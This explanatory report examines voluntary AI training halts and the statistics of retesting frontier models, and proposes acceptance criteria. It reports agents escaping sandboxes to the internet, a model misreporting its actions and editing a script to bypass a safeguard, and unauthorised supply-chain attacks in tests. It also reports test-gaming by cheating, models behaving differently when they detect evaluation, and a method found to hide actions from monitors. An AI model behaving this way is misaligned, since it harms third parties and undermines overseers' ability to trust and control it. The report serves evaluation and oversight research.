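The evidence for restarting came from OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company used its strongest models to attack the barriers around its training systems. Agents escaped from their sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments), moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to the passages quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that they also found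 a previously unknown way to attack Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. OpenAI fixed the flaws and notified the makers of the affected software.

This was a serious search for faults, and much better than the quick repair in July, but it is less clear what counted as a pass. OpenAI reported that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That wording does not rule out routes that are difficult to use, or that the monitors would notice. A company with several layers of protection might sensibly accept some of those. But the public learned of this standard only after training had resumed, and could not know whether OpenAI had set it before seeing the results.

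OpenAI also now trains its frontier models without live internet access, using an "offline world" of stored web pages. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company will keep this restriction until better safeguards justify lifting it, but has not explained what those safeguards would be. The restriction makes another escape less likely, but the agents may be just as inclined to try. In November OpenAI wrote that its strongest models continuously attack these barriers, so retesting continued after the restart.

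### The model that stayed on the shelf

GPT-6.1 Astra, a different model from the one that escaped on 20 September, is the clearest case of a failed evaluation stopping a release. In internal tests, it sometimes continued a task without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, or misreported what it had done. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026).

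The decision ended OpenAI's plans for an October launch and became public the day before its annual developer conference. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reported that the company planned to find out what had caused the decline and to keep refining the underlying model, perhaps for use in later versions of GPT-6. On 18 November, OpenAI was still citing GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it had held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

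Comparing a model with its predecessor gives the developer a simple reason to stop when the new one does worse. But this standard is weak if the predecessor was unsafe, and AISI's results raise doubts about whether GPT-6 Astra was safe. A new model that is slightly less honest than a very honest predecessor could also be less dangerous than one that improves on a dishonest predecessor.

### How OpenAI's halts compare

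OpenAI decided to halt in every case below. By November, it required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before external release. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

| Halt | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | Condition for resuming | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
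| Training pause after the July attack | The Hugging Face attack, and early signs of Astra's cyber capability | RL training of models meant for release, for two weeks; the largest run, until 28 August | Smaller-scale training and evaluations | New security requirements and more evidence of good behaviour | OpenAI attacked its own research environments, but announced the restart without a pass result for them |
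| Restriction of GPT-6 Astra, from 7 August | OpenAI could not rule out a critical cyber capability | Astra's release, and work below the new security standard | Astra work that met the standard | Safeguards that sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm | Yes, with results published in September |
| September pause | An agent reached the internet on 20 September | Training, evaluations and tool use for the most capable models | Attempts by OpenAI's agents to break out | Confidence in additional safeguards | Break-out tests and repairs, described on 23 October |
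| GPT-6.1 Astra | Failed behaviour evaluations | Public release | Work on the underlying model | Meeting OpenAI's safety standards | Model still held back on 18 November |

### Whether the voluntary halts worked

These episodes give some support to the view that developers can police themselves. OpenAI restricted Astra before it had confirmed a failure, accepted long delays, and gave up the GPT-6.1 launch over faults it found in its own tests. Its detection also improved. Agents first got onto the internet in May, and OpenAI did not grasp the scale of the problem until July, but in September an alert came within 15 minutes.

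The opposing view is that OpenAI was checking its own work. It chose what would trigger a halt, how to correct the problem and what evidence was enough to restart. It also chose when to tell people, so outsiders had no chance to question the October restart before it happened. The agent escaped on 20 September, only 23 days after OpenAI had restarted its largest run under supposedly adequate controls. One escape doesn't prove that those controls were carelessly designed, but an outside review in August might have found the gap.

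OpenAI let two nonprofits that study AI safety, METR and Redwood Research, each send one researcher to examine its monitoring between 21 July and 11 August. The researchers found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them that it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The nonprofits agreed to publish only a broad summary, and OpenAI could redact sensitive parts. Their review covered the monitoring system only as of 21 July or earlier, so it could not serve as a check on the October restart.

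Both views can be right, because stopping and restarting are separate decisions. There is good evidence from the GPT-6.1 Astra case that a company will sometimes stop voluntarily, and from the July restart that a company can resume without understanding what went wrong. An outside official with the same information might also have approved that restart, so having one would have helped only if the official had insisted on an explanation.

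The public knows about these halts because the companies disclosed them. A developer that saw a worrying result and carried on would have had no halt to announce, so the four episodes can't show how often developers ignore such results.

### Florida's request for an injunction

On 28 September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state court to temporarily forbid OpenAI to develop new models without independent safeguards and approval. He also asked the court to stop the company offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida. He had sued OpenAI in June, accusing it of marketing ChatGPT while concealing serious risks. The suit followed a review of chat logs between ChatGPT and the man accused of a fatal shooting at Florida State University, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026).

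Uthmeier relied partly on OpenAI's own words. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called for slower development, and Uthmeier argued in the motion that OpenAI's leaders had "asked the government to tie them to the mast". Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* reported that Uthmeier challenged Altman to join the request.

The order would have let someone outside the company decide whether to release a model, as critics of voluntary halts want. But it would have applied to all new models, whether or not they had failed a test, so it was closer to a licensing requirement than a halt-and-retest rule. The terms WLRN lists do not specify who would approve a model or what evidence would be needed. An order against OpenAI alone would also have left its competitors free to continue.

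OpenAI responded by citing its September pause and its promise to resume only when it was confident in its safeguards. It also offered to work with Florida and other states on industry-wide rules. The judge had not ruled when FOX 13's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* described the case in late September. OpenAI ended the pause three days after Uthmeier filed the motion.

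## How uncertain are the results of frontier AI evaluations?

Frontier AI evaluation results are often uncertain enough to turn a pass into a failure or vice versa. On a test of 50 tasks, chance alone can easily move a model's score by 10 percentage points. Running more tasks reduces this variation but not systematic errors, such as those caused by a badly built test or by a model that behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. In June 2026, one group of testers got estimates of a model's ability that differed by a factor of more than 20, depending on how they scored its cheating.

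### The margin of error on a pass rate

Suppose a model completes 60 per cent of 50 hacking tasks. Another 50 tasks of the same kind would probably give a different figure, and the standard error measures how much the figure typically varies. For a pass rate p on n independent tasks, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). Here that is √(0.6 × 0.4/50), or about 6.9 percentage points. About 95 per cent of results fall within 1.96 standard errors (here roughly 14 points) of the true rate, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46 to 74 per cent. If a safety framework required stronger safeguards at 50 per cent, this result would not show whether the model's true rate had reached that threshold.

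Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks, and getting it down to 3 points takes about 1,000.

Even a test with 1,000 tasks may give a less precise result than it seems to. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a test's questions as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. The simple formula for the standard error works if evaluators drew each question separately, but they often write questions in groups. For example, a reading test called DROP has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage will probably get several questions about it wrong.

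Miller's correction adjusts the standard error for how closely the scores within each group of questions move together. If they always match, each group counts as a single question. When he applied the correction to Anthropic models' results on DROP, the standard error was 3.05 times what the simple formula gave. The 9,622 questions gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones.

Running the same tasks again also helps less than adding new ones. Scores vary partly because the model may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next, and partly because of which tasks the evaluators chose. Repeated attempts reduce only the first kind of variation. In Miller's example, where the tasks range evenly from impossible to trivial, two attempts at each task cut the variance by a third compared with one, four cut it by half, and no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds.

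This is a problem for tests of dangerous abilities, because repeating a task is much cheaper than building a new one. The UK's AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network for models to break into, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version of OpenAI's Astra, cost $168.

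Miller advises against making results look steadier by lowering the model's temperature, which controls how random its outputs are. In one of his examples, a model that averages 67 per cent on a true-or-false test scores 75 per cent when the temperature is set so low that it always gives its most likely answer. The new score varies less, but it no longer describes the model at its normal setting.

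A better way to gain precision when comparing two models is to give both the same tasks and subtract their scores task by task. The same tasks tend to be hard for different models, so much of the variation in difficulty cancels out. If the two sets of scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the difference, according to Miller's formula. A developer could compare a repaired model with the original this way, as long as it had not trained the repaired model on those tasks.

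### Small tests and rare acts

Miller's formulas rely on the assumption that the average of many results follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue that this assumption is poor for tests with fewer than a few hundred tasks. They simulated many test results with known true pass rates and checked how often the calculated range contained the true rate. With 100 tasks, a range meant to contain the true rate 95 per cent of the time did so only 92.5 per cent. The ranges were less reliable for smaller tests, and Miller's correction for grouped questions did not solve the problem.

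Bowyer and colleagues recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which calculates the spread from each possible true rate instead of from the observed rate. For example, in one of AISI's earlier tests, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The simple formula gives a range from −5 to 45 per cent, even though a pass rate cannot be negative. The Wilson interval runs from 6 to 51 per cent.

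The simple formula for the standard error fails when every result is the same. If a model never does something forbidden, p and the standard error are both zero, even after only three runs.

This case needs a different calculation. If the model does the forbidden thing with probability p in each run, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. With a 5 per cent cutoff, the highest p that is still plausible after n clean runs satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, or about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

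If a model completes 100 test runs without doing a forbidden thing, the true rate at which it does that thing could still be 3 per cent. After 1,000 such runs, the rate could still be 0.3 per cent, and a model with that rate doing a million tasks a day would do the forbidden thing 3,000 times a day. These estimates assume that the runs are independent, that they resemble the model's real work, and that nobody kept running new batches until one had no failures.

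It can take many runs to see a rare fault. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket, reports that monitors raised 34 serious flags for GPT-6 Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol across 54,218 tasks in OpenAI's simulation of internal coding work. In one flagged case, Astra changed a script to get round a safeguard on a live system. If OpenAI had run only 500 tasks, it would have had about an even chance of seeing no flags for Sol, and a 73 per cent chance of seeing none for Astra. Over the full set, the gap of 39 flags is nearly four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

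### How much runs of the same test differ

AISI published its results from Zero Energy in December 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and the median was 15.4 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). If AISI had stopped every run at 15 hours, the model would have scored about 50 per cent instead of 100. The older GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, but its median was 42.6 hours, so a 40-hour limit would have turned more than half of those successes into failures.

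A result of 12 successes out of 12 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the true failure rate could be as high as 22 per cent by the exact version of the 3/n calculation.

AISI has released a tool that uses computing more sensibly by running each task in an evaluation until its results are precise or stable enough. This is much safer than stopping as soon as the model passes, because the decision to stop does not depend on getting the answer the developer wants.

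### Errors that every run shares

Weak elicitation is one such error. AISI found that raising its computing limits changed both the measured ability of AI agents and how fast that ability appeared to be growing. It regards the Zero Energy results as a minimum, because better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide might improve them. AISI had expected that no model released in 2026 would break into the network, so even experts can badly underestimate how well models will perform.

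A flawed task can make a model look more or less capable than it is. In Zero Energy, a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the computers on the outside. Every run had this advantage, so more runs would not have removed the error. The network also had no security team watching for attacks. These conditions made the test easier, while any weakness in elicitation made the models look worse, and nobody knows how far the errors cancel out. AISI plans to test models that start inside the network and models that start outside it, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

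Developers also make mistakes when evaluating their own models. Nineteen days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI revised the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had misconfigured the evaluation.

Graders are another source of error. Evaluators often use other AI models to grade results because runs can be far too long for a person to read. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, for example, used 73.1 million tokens (small pieces of text). AISI checked its graders against human judgement in its September test of GPT-6 Astra. AISI's tools still missed some of the model's statements that its surroundings were simulated, because the model's reasoning differed too much from that of earlier models.

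Even a good grader can distort the measured rate of a rare behaviour. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model misbehaves in 0.1 per cent of runs, and that the grader catches 90 per cent of these but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other runs. The measured rate will be about 1.1 per cent, 11 times the true rate.

### How long a task could GPT-5.6 Sol complete?

AISI reported in July 2026 finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A month earlier, cheating had made it almost impossible for the nonprofit METR (2026) to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's ability.

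METR wanted to estimate the 50 per cent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the time a human would need for tasks that the model succeeds at 50 per cent of the time, not how long the model can keep running (eWEEK, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*).

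Sol often exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the task did not allow. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same supporting software. The estimate therefore depended on how METR scored those attempts.

| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
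|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | None given |

None of these methods is clearly right. A model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting cheating as failure can understate its ability. Counting it as success probably overstates that ability, because copying an answer does not show that the model could have worked it out. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, so the interval became very wide.

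Each interval covers only the uncertainty that remains after METR chooses a scoring method. The interval for the usual method ends at 40 hours, below both of the other estimates, so someone who saw only that row would be far too confident. If a safety framework set a hypothetical limit of 50 hours, Sol would pass under METR's usual method and fail under the other two. More runs of the same tasks would probably just produce more cheating. Removing the loopholes would help more, and clearer instructions might too, since METR believes that a task's wording affects how often models cheat.

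METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust. It still concluded that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models and did not meet OpenAI's "critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores supplied by OpenAI. This was a reasonable judgement, but it would be a weak basis for releasing a model after a halt, because the trend can't show whether a particular model departs from it and the scores came from the company that wanted to release the model. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post, although METR reports that this did not change its conclusions.

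### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test can bias the result in either direction. If it concludes that its surroundings are simulated, it may do things it would avoid in the real world, and the test will overstate the danger. It may also behave better than usual because it suspects that someone is checking its behaviour, which can produce a false pass.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found signs of both in eight models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The researchers, who work at AISI, gave the models simulated cybersecurity challenges and measured how often they attacked people outside the challenge. Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60 per cent of runs, while three newer Anthropic models did so in 1 per cent or fewer.

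The newer Anthropic models appear to behave much better than Mythos 5, but some or all of the improvement may not be real. Mythos 5 considered the possibility that its behaviour was being tested in only 2 per cent of runs, while the newer models did so much more often. The researchers could not tell whether the newer models were better behaved or just better at spotting the test.

One of them, Opus 5.5, never delivered an attack. If AISI ran each of its 100 scenarios five times, as it had in an earlier test, the highest plausible rate under the 3/n rule is 0.6 per cent. If the five runs of a scenario tend to have the same result, the limit is closer to 3 per cent. Neither figure accounts for the possibility that Opus 5.5 behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested.

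The model's belief that its targets were simulated also does not excuse its bad behaviour. The evaluation followed an incident in July 2026, when Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during an AISI test while stating that they were part of the simulation. Its justifications were poor. For example, it often treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that a software project had no human maintainer, although human programmers use such assistants too.

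Asking a model what it would do isn't a reliable substitute for watching it. The researchers re-created the incident in a simulation and edited Mythos 5's notes to add evidence that its target was a real person. With enough evidence, the model usually answered correctly that an attack would cause harm, but it kept attacking when it resumed the task, so a test that used only questions would have given a false pass. Even when its notes explicitly told it not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 samples.

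### Did Astra really attack more often than Sol?

AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 raises both kinds of uncertainty. Astra completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) also reported these figures. GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack, but AISI tested it on fewer scenarios.

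In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026), an AI model wrote 100 scenarios and AISI ran each one five times, which implies about 500 runs per tested model. In a typical scenario, the tested model had a difficult cybersecurity challenge, a list of permitted targets and notes on earlier failed attempts. It also seemed to have internet access that someone had left on by accident. In fact, another AI model wrote every response it received, so its actions could not harm anyone.

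If the runs were independent, the difference of 22.9 percentage points between Astra's and Sol's rates would have a margin of error of about 4.5 points at 95 per cent confidence. But five runs of the same scenario are likely to have similar outcomes. In the worst case, all five would always match, so each model would have only 100 independent results and the margin would be about 10 points. Even with that margin, Astra's rate would be at least 12 points higher than Sol's. Comparing the models scenario by scenario would probably narrow the margin.

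AISI's choice of scenarios does not explain the gap either. The 100 scenarios included ten that had most often led Astra to misbehave in early testing, and Astra attacked in 26 of 50 runs on those ten. If those runs are part of the main result, leaving them out reduces Astra's rate to about 27 per cent. Sol's rate on the other 90 could not be much above 7 per cent, even if all its attacks came from them. The sample therefore supports the claim that Astra attacked more often than Sol in this test.

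It is harder to know why Astra attacked more often than Sol and GPT-5.5. In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82 per cent of runs. The test software always replied with an automated message telling it to proceed using its best judgement, and Astra treated this as permission in 44 per cent of runs. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked, so the automated reply may account for some of the difference. A human supervisor might have refused. This hardly excuses Astra's attacks, since it sometimes recognised that the message was automated and attacked anyway.

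Astra was also much more likely than Sol to notice the simulation. In AISI's November results for the same evaluation, Astra stated in 89 per cent of runs that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24 per cent for Sol. AISI thinks this may have contributed to some of the attacks, but does not know how much. Astra sometimes attacked targets that it had earlier described as probably real. Some of its evidence for a simulation was also wrong. For example, it counted 63 characters in a 64-character code.

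The November report gives attack rates of 32 per cent for Astra and 7 per cent for Sol, close to the September figures. Even if the November figures came from entirely new runs, they would show only that the test gives similar results each time, because Astra could detect the simulation just as easily in the new runs.

The wording of the instructions also had a large effect. When AISI added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope", Astra's attacks on the ten scenarios fell from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49. The 29.2 per cent figure comes from scenarios that AISI designed to provoke attacks, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, so it is not a general rate at which Astra attacks people. But some runs ended before the model got past the early stages of an attack, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

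OpenAI's tests had ranked the two models in the opposite order, and chance explains neither result well. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

### Where the likeness to a pressure gauge ends

The negative pressure test at Macondo also had systematic errors, first from the leaking annular preventer and then from the kill line, which had probably clogged. The crew would have learned nothing new by watching that line for another hour. They could have used the drill pipe pressure to correct the mistake, because it should have matched the pressure in the kill line.

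Two evaluations of an AI model can disagree even when neither test is faulty. Astra, for example, may stay within its limits on ordinary coding tasks but exceed them when it is stuck on a hacking challenge. Evaluators also cannot calculate what result a safe model should give, as engineers can calculate that a sound well would return about 3.5 barrels. And they can rarely check a test against a model whose true behaviour they already know, as an engineer can check a gauge against a known pressure.

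The most important difference is that a model, unlike cement, can influence its own test. The spacer was just as likely to clog the kill line whether the cement was good or bad. But a model inclined to deceive its developer may also try to deceive its evaluators, so false passes may be most common among the models that are most important to catch.

METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's cheating was so easy to see, since it suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour as well. METR would worry more if later models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It does not think a traditional evaluation before release can rule this out, because doing so would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

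## How could a halt-and-retest rule be written for an uncertain evaluation?

The rule would have to fix three numbers before anyone sees a result: the highest acceptable rate of bad behaviour, how many times to run the model, and how many bad runs still count as a pass. It would also have to treat an inconclusive result as a failure. Suppose an evaluation puts a model through simulated tasks and counts the runs in which it does something forbidden, such as attacking a target outside its instructions, and the developer may release the model only if its true rate of bad runs is below 1 per cent. A good criterion would be to pass the model if at most four runs in 1,000 are bad. This keeps the risk of a wrong result by chance small with a modest number of runs. However, no such criterion can catch a model that behaves well only in tests.

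### Choosing the number of runs

The simplest criterion is that the retest must produce no bad runs. If a model's true rate of bad runs is p, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)^n. When p is 1 per cent, this chance falls below 5 per cent once n reaches 299, a figure that Kaur (2026) also gives in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. A model right at a 1 per cent limit would therefore pass a 299-run retest about 5 per cent of the time.

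Good models often fail this test too. A model at 0.5 per cent passes only 22 per cent of the time. Even a model at 0.1 per cent, ten times better than it needs to be, passes only 74 per cent of the time, so about one such model in four would miss its launch because of a false alarm.

A developer in that position would like to retest the unchanged model with another 299 runs. A retest would raise the 0.1 per cent model's chance of passing to 93 per cent, but it would also raise the chance for a model at the limit to 1 − (1 − 0.0495)², or about 10 per cent.

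Allowing a few bad runs in a longer test works much better. If each run has a probability p of being bad, the probability of exactly k bad runs in n is C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k runs are bad. For a model with p at 1 per cent, the chance of no bad runs in 1,000 is 0.004 per cent, of one 0.04 per cent, of two 0.22 per cent, of three 0.74 per cent and of four 1.86 per cent. The chance of at most four is the sum of these, about 3 per cent.

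| Acceptance criterion | Model at 1% passes | Model at 0.5% passes | Model at 0.1% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 runs, none bad | 5% | 22% | 74% |
| 299 runs, none bad, with one free retest | 10% | 40% | 93% |
| 628 runs, at most two bad | 5% | 39% | 97% |
| 1,000 runs, at most four bad | 3% | 44% | Over 99% |

The free retest takes up to 598 runs over two attempts of 299, about as many as the 628-run test. But the 628-run test clears more of the very safe models and half as many of those at the limit. This is because it counts every bad run, while a retest discards the bad runs from the first attempt. A regulator worried about false alarms should therefore allow a longer test rather than more retries.

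The extra runs also cost little compared with a false alarm. A typical run in AISI's Zero Energy test cost $168, and at that price increasing the number of runs from 299 to 1,000 would cost about $118,000. A model that behaves badly in 0.5 per cent of runs would still fail the 1,000-run test more than half the time, but a developer confident that its model's rate was that low could pay for 10,000 runs. If at most 80 bad runs were allowed, that model would almost certainly pass, while a model at the limit would pass only about 2 per cent of the time.

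These figures assume that the runs are independent. Kaur gives a standard correction, which divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between them. If a tester runs 100 scenarios ten times each and ρ is 0.1, the 1,000 runs count as about 526 independent runs. Running 1,000 different scenarios once each avoids this reduction but requires writing more scenarios. A single cause can also produce several forbidden acts in one run. BSI's *sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes*, a factory inspection standard, deals with a similar problem by counting each item as good or bad, however many faults it has.

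### Why 1 per cent?

A developer could fairly object that the limit is arbitrary. The harm from a 1 per cent rate depends on how often real work resembles the test. Suppose a model does a million tasks a day and one in 10,000 is like the test scenarios. It then does 100 such tasks a day and, at a 1 per cent rate, does the forbidden thing about once. If one task in 100 is like the scenarios, it does the forbidden thing about 100 times a day. Nobody knows these frequencies well, and testers often design scenarios to provoke bad behaviour. A coal mine's methane limit is easier to defend because engineers know roughly what concentration explodes.

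There is also no agreed way to combine limits. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers' frameworks mostly cover whether each risk is acceptable on its own, and often omit how to judge the total risk. A model just inside ten separate limits might still be too dangerous overall.

A regulator can make the choice less arbitrary by starting from how bad each mistake would be. If it thinks that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, it should allow release only when the odds that the model is unsafe are 1 to 100 or lower. Kaur calculates that 915 clean runs would be enough if the model was initially equally likely to have a bad-run rate of 1 per cent or 0.5 per cent. But this would be unworkable as an acceptance criterion, because a model with a 0.5 per cent rate would produce 915 clean runs only about 1 per cent of the time.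 A test does better if it permits some bad runs and compares 1 per cent with a more clearly safe rate, such as 0.1 per cent. Starting from even odds, passing with at most four bad runs in 1,000 lowers the odds that the model is unsafe to about 1 to 35, and a limit of three lowers them to about 1 to 97.

An imperfect limit is still useful if the developer can't change it after a bad result. The men in the Deepwater Horizon's drill shack persuaded themselves that the well had passed the test partly because they had no number to compare their readings with. Regulators could revise the limit as they learn from incidents, but a looser limit should apply only to later models, not to one that has just failed.

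### Who bears the doubt

OIML's guide to measurement describes three ways to handle a result close to a limit. Under simple acceptance, an item passes if its measured value is within the limit, and the producer and the user share the risk of a wrong verdict. Right at the limit, that verdict can be wrong half the time. Guarded acceptance makes the criterion stricter than the limit by a margin called a guard band, so doubtful results count against the producer. Guarded rejection puts the band on the other side of the limit, as police do when they ticket only drivers who are clearly speeding.

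A common guard band is twice the standard uncertainty. If errors follow a bell curve, this keeps the chance of wrongly accepting an item at 2.3 per cent or less. The 1,000-run test has almost the same margin. The limit is 1 per cent, but the model passes only if its measured rate is 0.4 per cent or less, which leaves a guard band of 0.6 percentage points. The standard uncertainty at the limit is √(0.01 × 0.99/1,000), or about 0.31 points, so the band is about 1.9 times that. With 299 runs, the uncertainty is 0.58 points, and a band of twice that would be wider than the limit, so a test this short cannot allow even one bad run.

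Guard bands have begun to appear in AI testing. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) uses one in its criteria for a system meant to help with underground navigation and rescue. Random guessing would produce a certain kind of wrong answer 55.8 per cent of the time, and the system may be rolled out only if it makes that error less than half as often. Half is a convenient margin and isn't calculated from the measurement's uncertainty, but it is better than no margin. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that frontier developers often omit the safety margin that the EU's code of practice requires.

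When an evaluation's result is uncertain, the burden of proof can decide whether a model may be used. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of models' knowledge of Australian clinical policy, has a pass mark of 95 per cent. GPT-6 Astra Pro answered 127 of 137 questions correctly, or 92.7 per cent, but the margin of error ran from 87.1 to 96.0 per cent, which includes the pass mark, so the official verdict is "undecided". A hospital could use the model if critics had to prove it inadequate, but not if the developer had to prove it adequate.

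For a dangerous behaviour, the burden of proof should fall on the developer, because it profits from the release and can pay for more runs. This also removes much of the incentive to test less. With a 5 per cent ceiling on false passes, a developer that does fewer than 299 runs cannot pass, while one that does enough additional runs can pass despite a few bad ones. If the burden fell on the regulator, the developer would benefit from running a short test that found nothing.

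The rule should also account for possible errors by the evaluator. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes such a rule for changes that AI agents make to themselves. An update passes only if the improvement still exceeds a set margin after the tester subtracts one allowance for the small sample and another for the evaluator's errors. Keeping the allowances separate shows whether an inconclusive result calls for more runs or a better evaluator.

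When an act is rare, the grader's errors can affect the result more than the sample does. If the grader wrongly flags 1 per cent of clean runs, even a model that commits the act in 0.1 per cent of runs will nearly always fail the 1,000-run test. People could check every flagged run, which would remove most false alarms but would not find acts the grader missed. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) instead adjusts the threshold for the AI judge's errors, to try to limit the chance of certifying an unreliable model.

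### Stopping the test early

A fixed test of 1,000 runs wastes effort on a model that does badly from the start. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, set out a method for stopping a test as soon as the evidence is strong enough. For the 1 per cent limit, the tester picks a clearly safe rate of bad runs, say 0.1 per cent, and keeps a score that starts at 1. Each clean run multiplies the score by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, because a clean run is slightly more likely from a model at the safe rate than from one at the limit. Each bad run divides the score by 10, because a bad run is ten times as likely from the model at the limit. To keep both kinds of error at about 5 per cent, the model passes if the score reaches 19 (0.95/0.05) and fails if the score drops to 1/19.

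A model with no bad runs passes after 326. If it has one bad run, it needs 581 runs to pass, and if it has a second by run 185, it fails at once. On average, the test takes about 410 runs for a model with a bad-run rate of 0.1 per cent and about 250 for one with a rate of 1 per cent. Their chances of passing are close to those in the fixed test of 628 runs. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that, for a choice between two such rates, no test with the same error rates needs fewer runs on average. A model whose true rate lies between the two can occasionally take much longer, so the rule should set a maximum number of runs, after which an undecided model fails.

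Wald's method lets a tester stop early without the usual rise in false passes. In an ordinary test, if the tester keeps adding runs and stops as soon as the model passes, the chance of a false pass grows with every look at the results. *AusClinBench* acknowledges this weakness in its own rule, which has no maximum number of questions. *CELEUS* (2026) avoids it with e-processes, running scores that do not grow on average if the model is unsafe. For an unsafe model, the chance that such a score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the tester looks. Wald's score has the same property for any model at or above the 1 per cent limit.

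*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) applies Wald's method to AI agents and adds "inconclusive" as an official verdict. Bhardwaj calculates that a conventional check of 50 scenarios, with 100 runs each, could cost $25,000 to $75,000 every time a company changes its agent. He reports that Wald's method reduced the number of runs by 78 per cent in experiments on ordinary work such as customer support, although he also gives a general figure of about 50 per cent. For a rare forbidden act, the method needs about 35 per cent fewer runs than the 628-run test if the model's rate is 0.1 per cent, and about 60 per cent fewer if its rate is at the limit.

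### The retest after a correction

Even honest retests give an unsafe model more chances to pass. A model that stays at the 1 per cent limit through ten failed corrections has about a 25 per cent chance of passing at least one of the ten 1,000-run retests. The rule should therefore limit the number of retests in advance, as the FDA requires for drugs, and could also make each one stricter. If it allows three tests, with at most four bad runs in the first, three in the second and two in the third, a model at the limit has only about a 4 per cent chance of passing any of them. A model really corrected to 0.1 per cent would still pass the third test 92 per cent of the time. Stricter retests also make sense because a model that has just failed is more likely to be unsafe than one that nobody has tested.

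For borderline results, factories have a fairer alternative to a retest that ignores the first failures. They test more items and count the failures from both rounds. In an example from Auburn University's *Sequential Acceptance Testing*, an inspector tests 50 items from a large batch, accepts the batch if at most one is defective, and rejects it if more than four are. If two, three or four are defective, the inspector tests another 100 and accepts the batch only if the total across all 150 is at most four.

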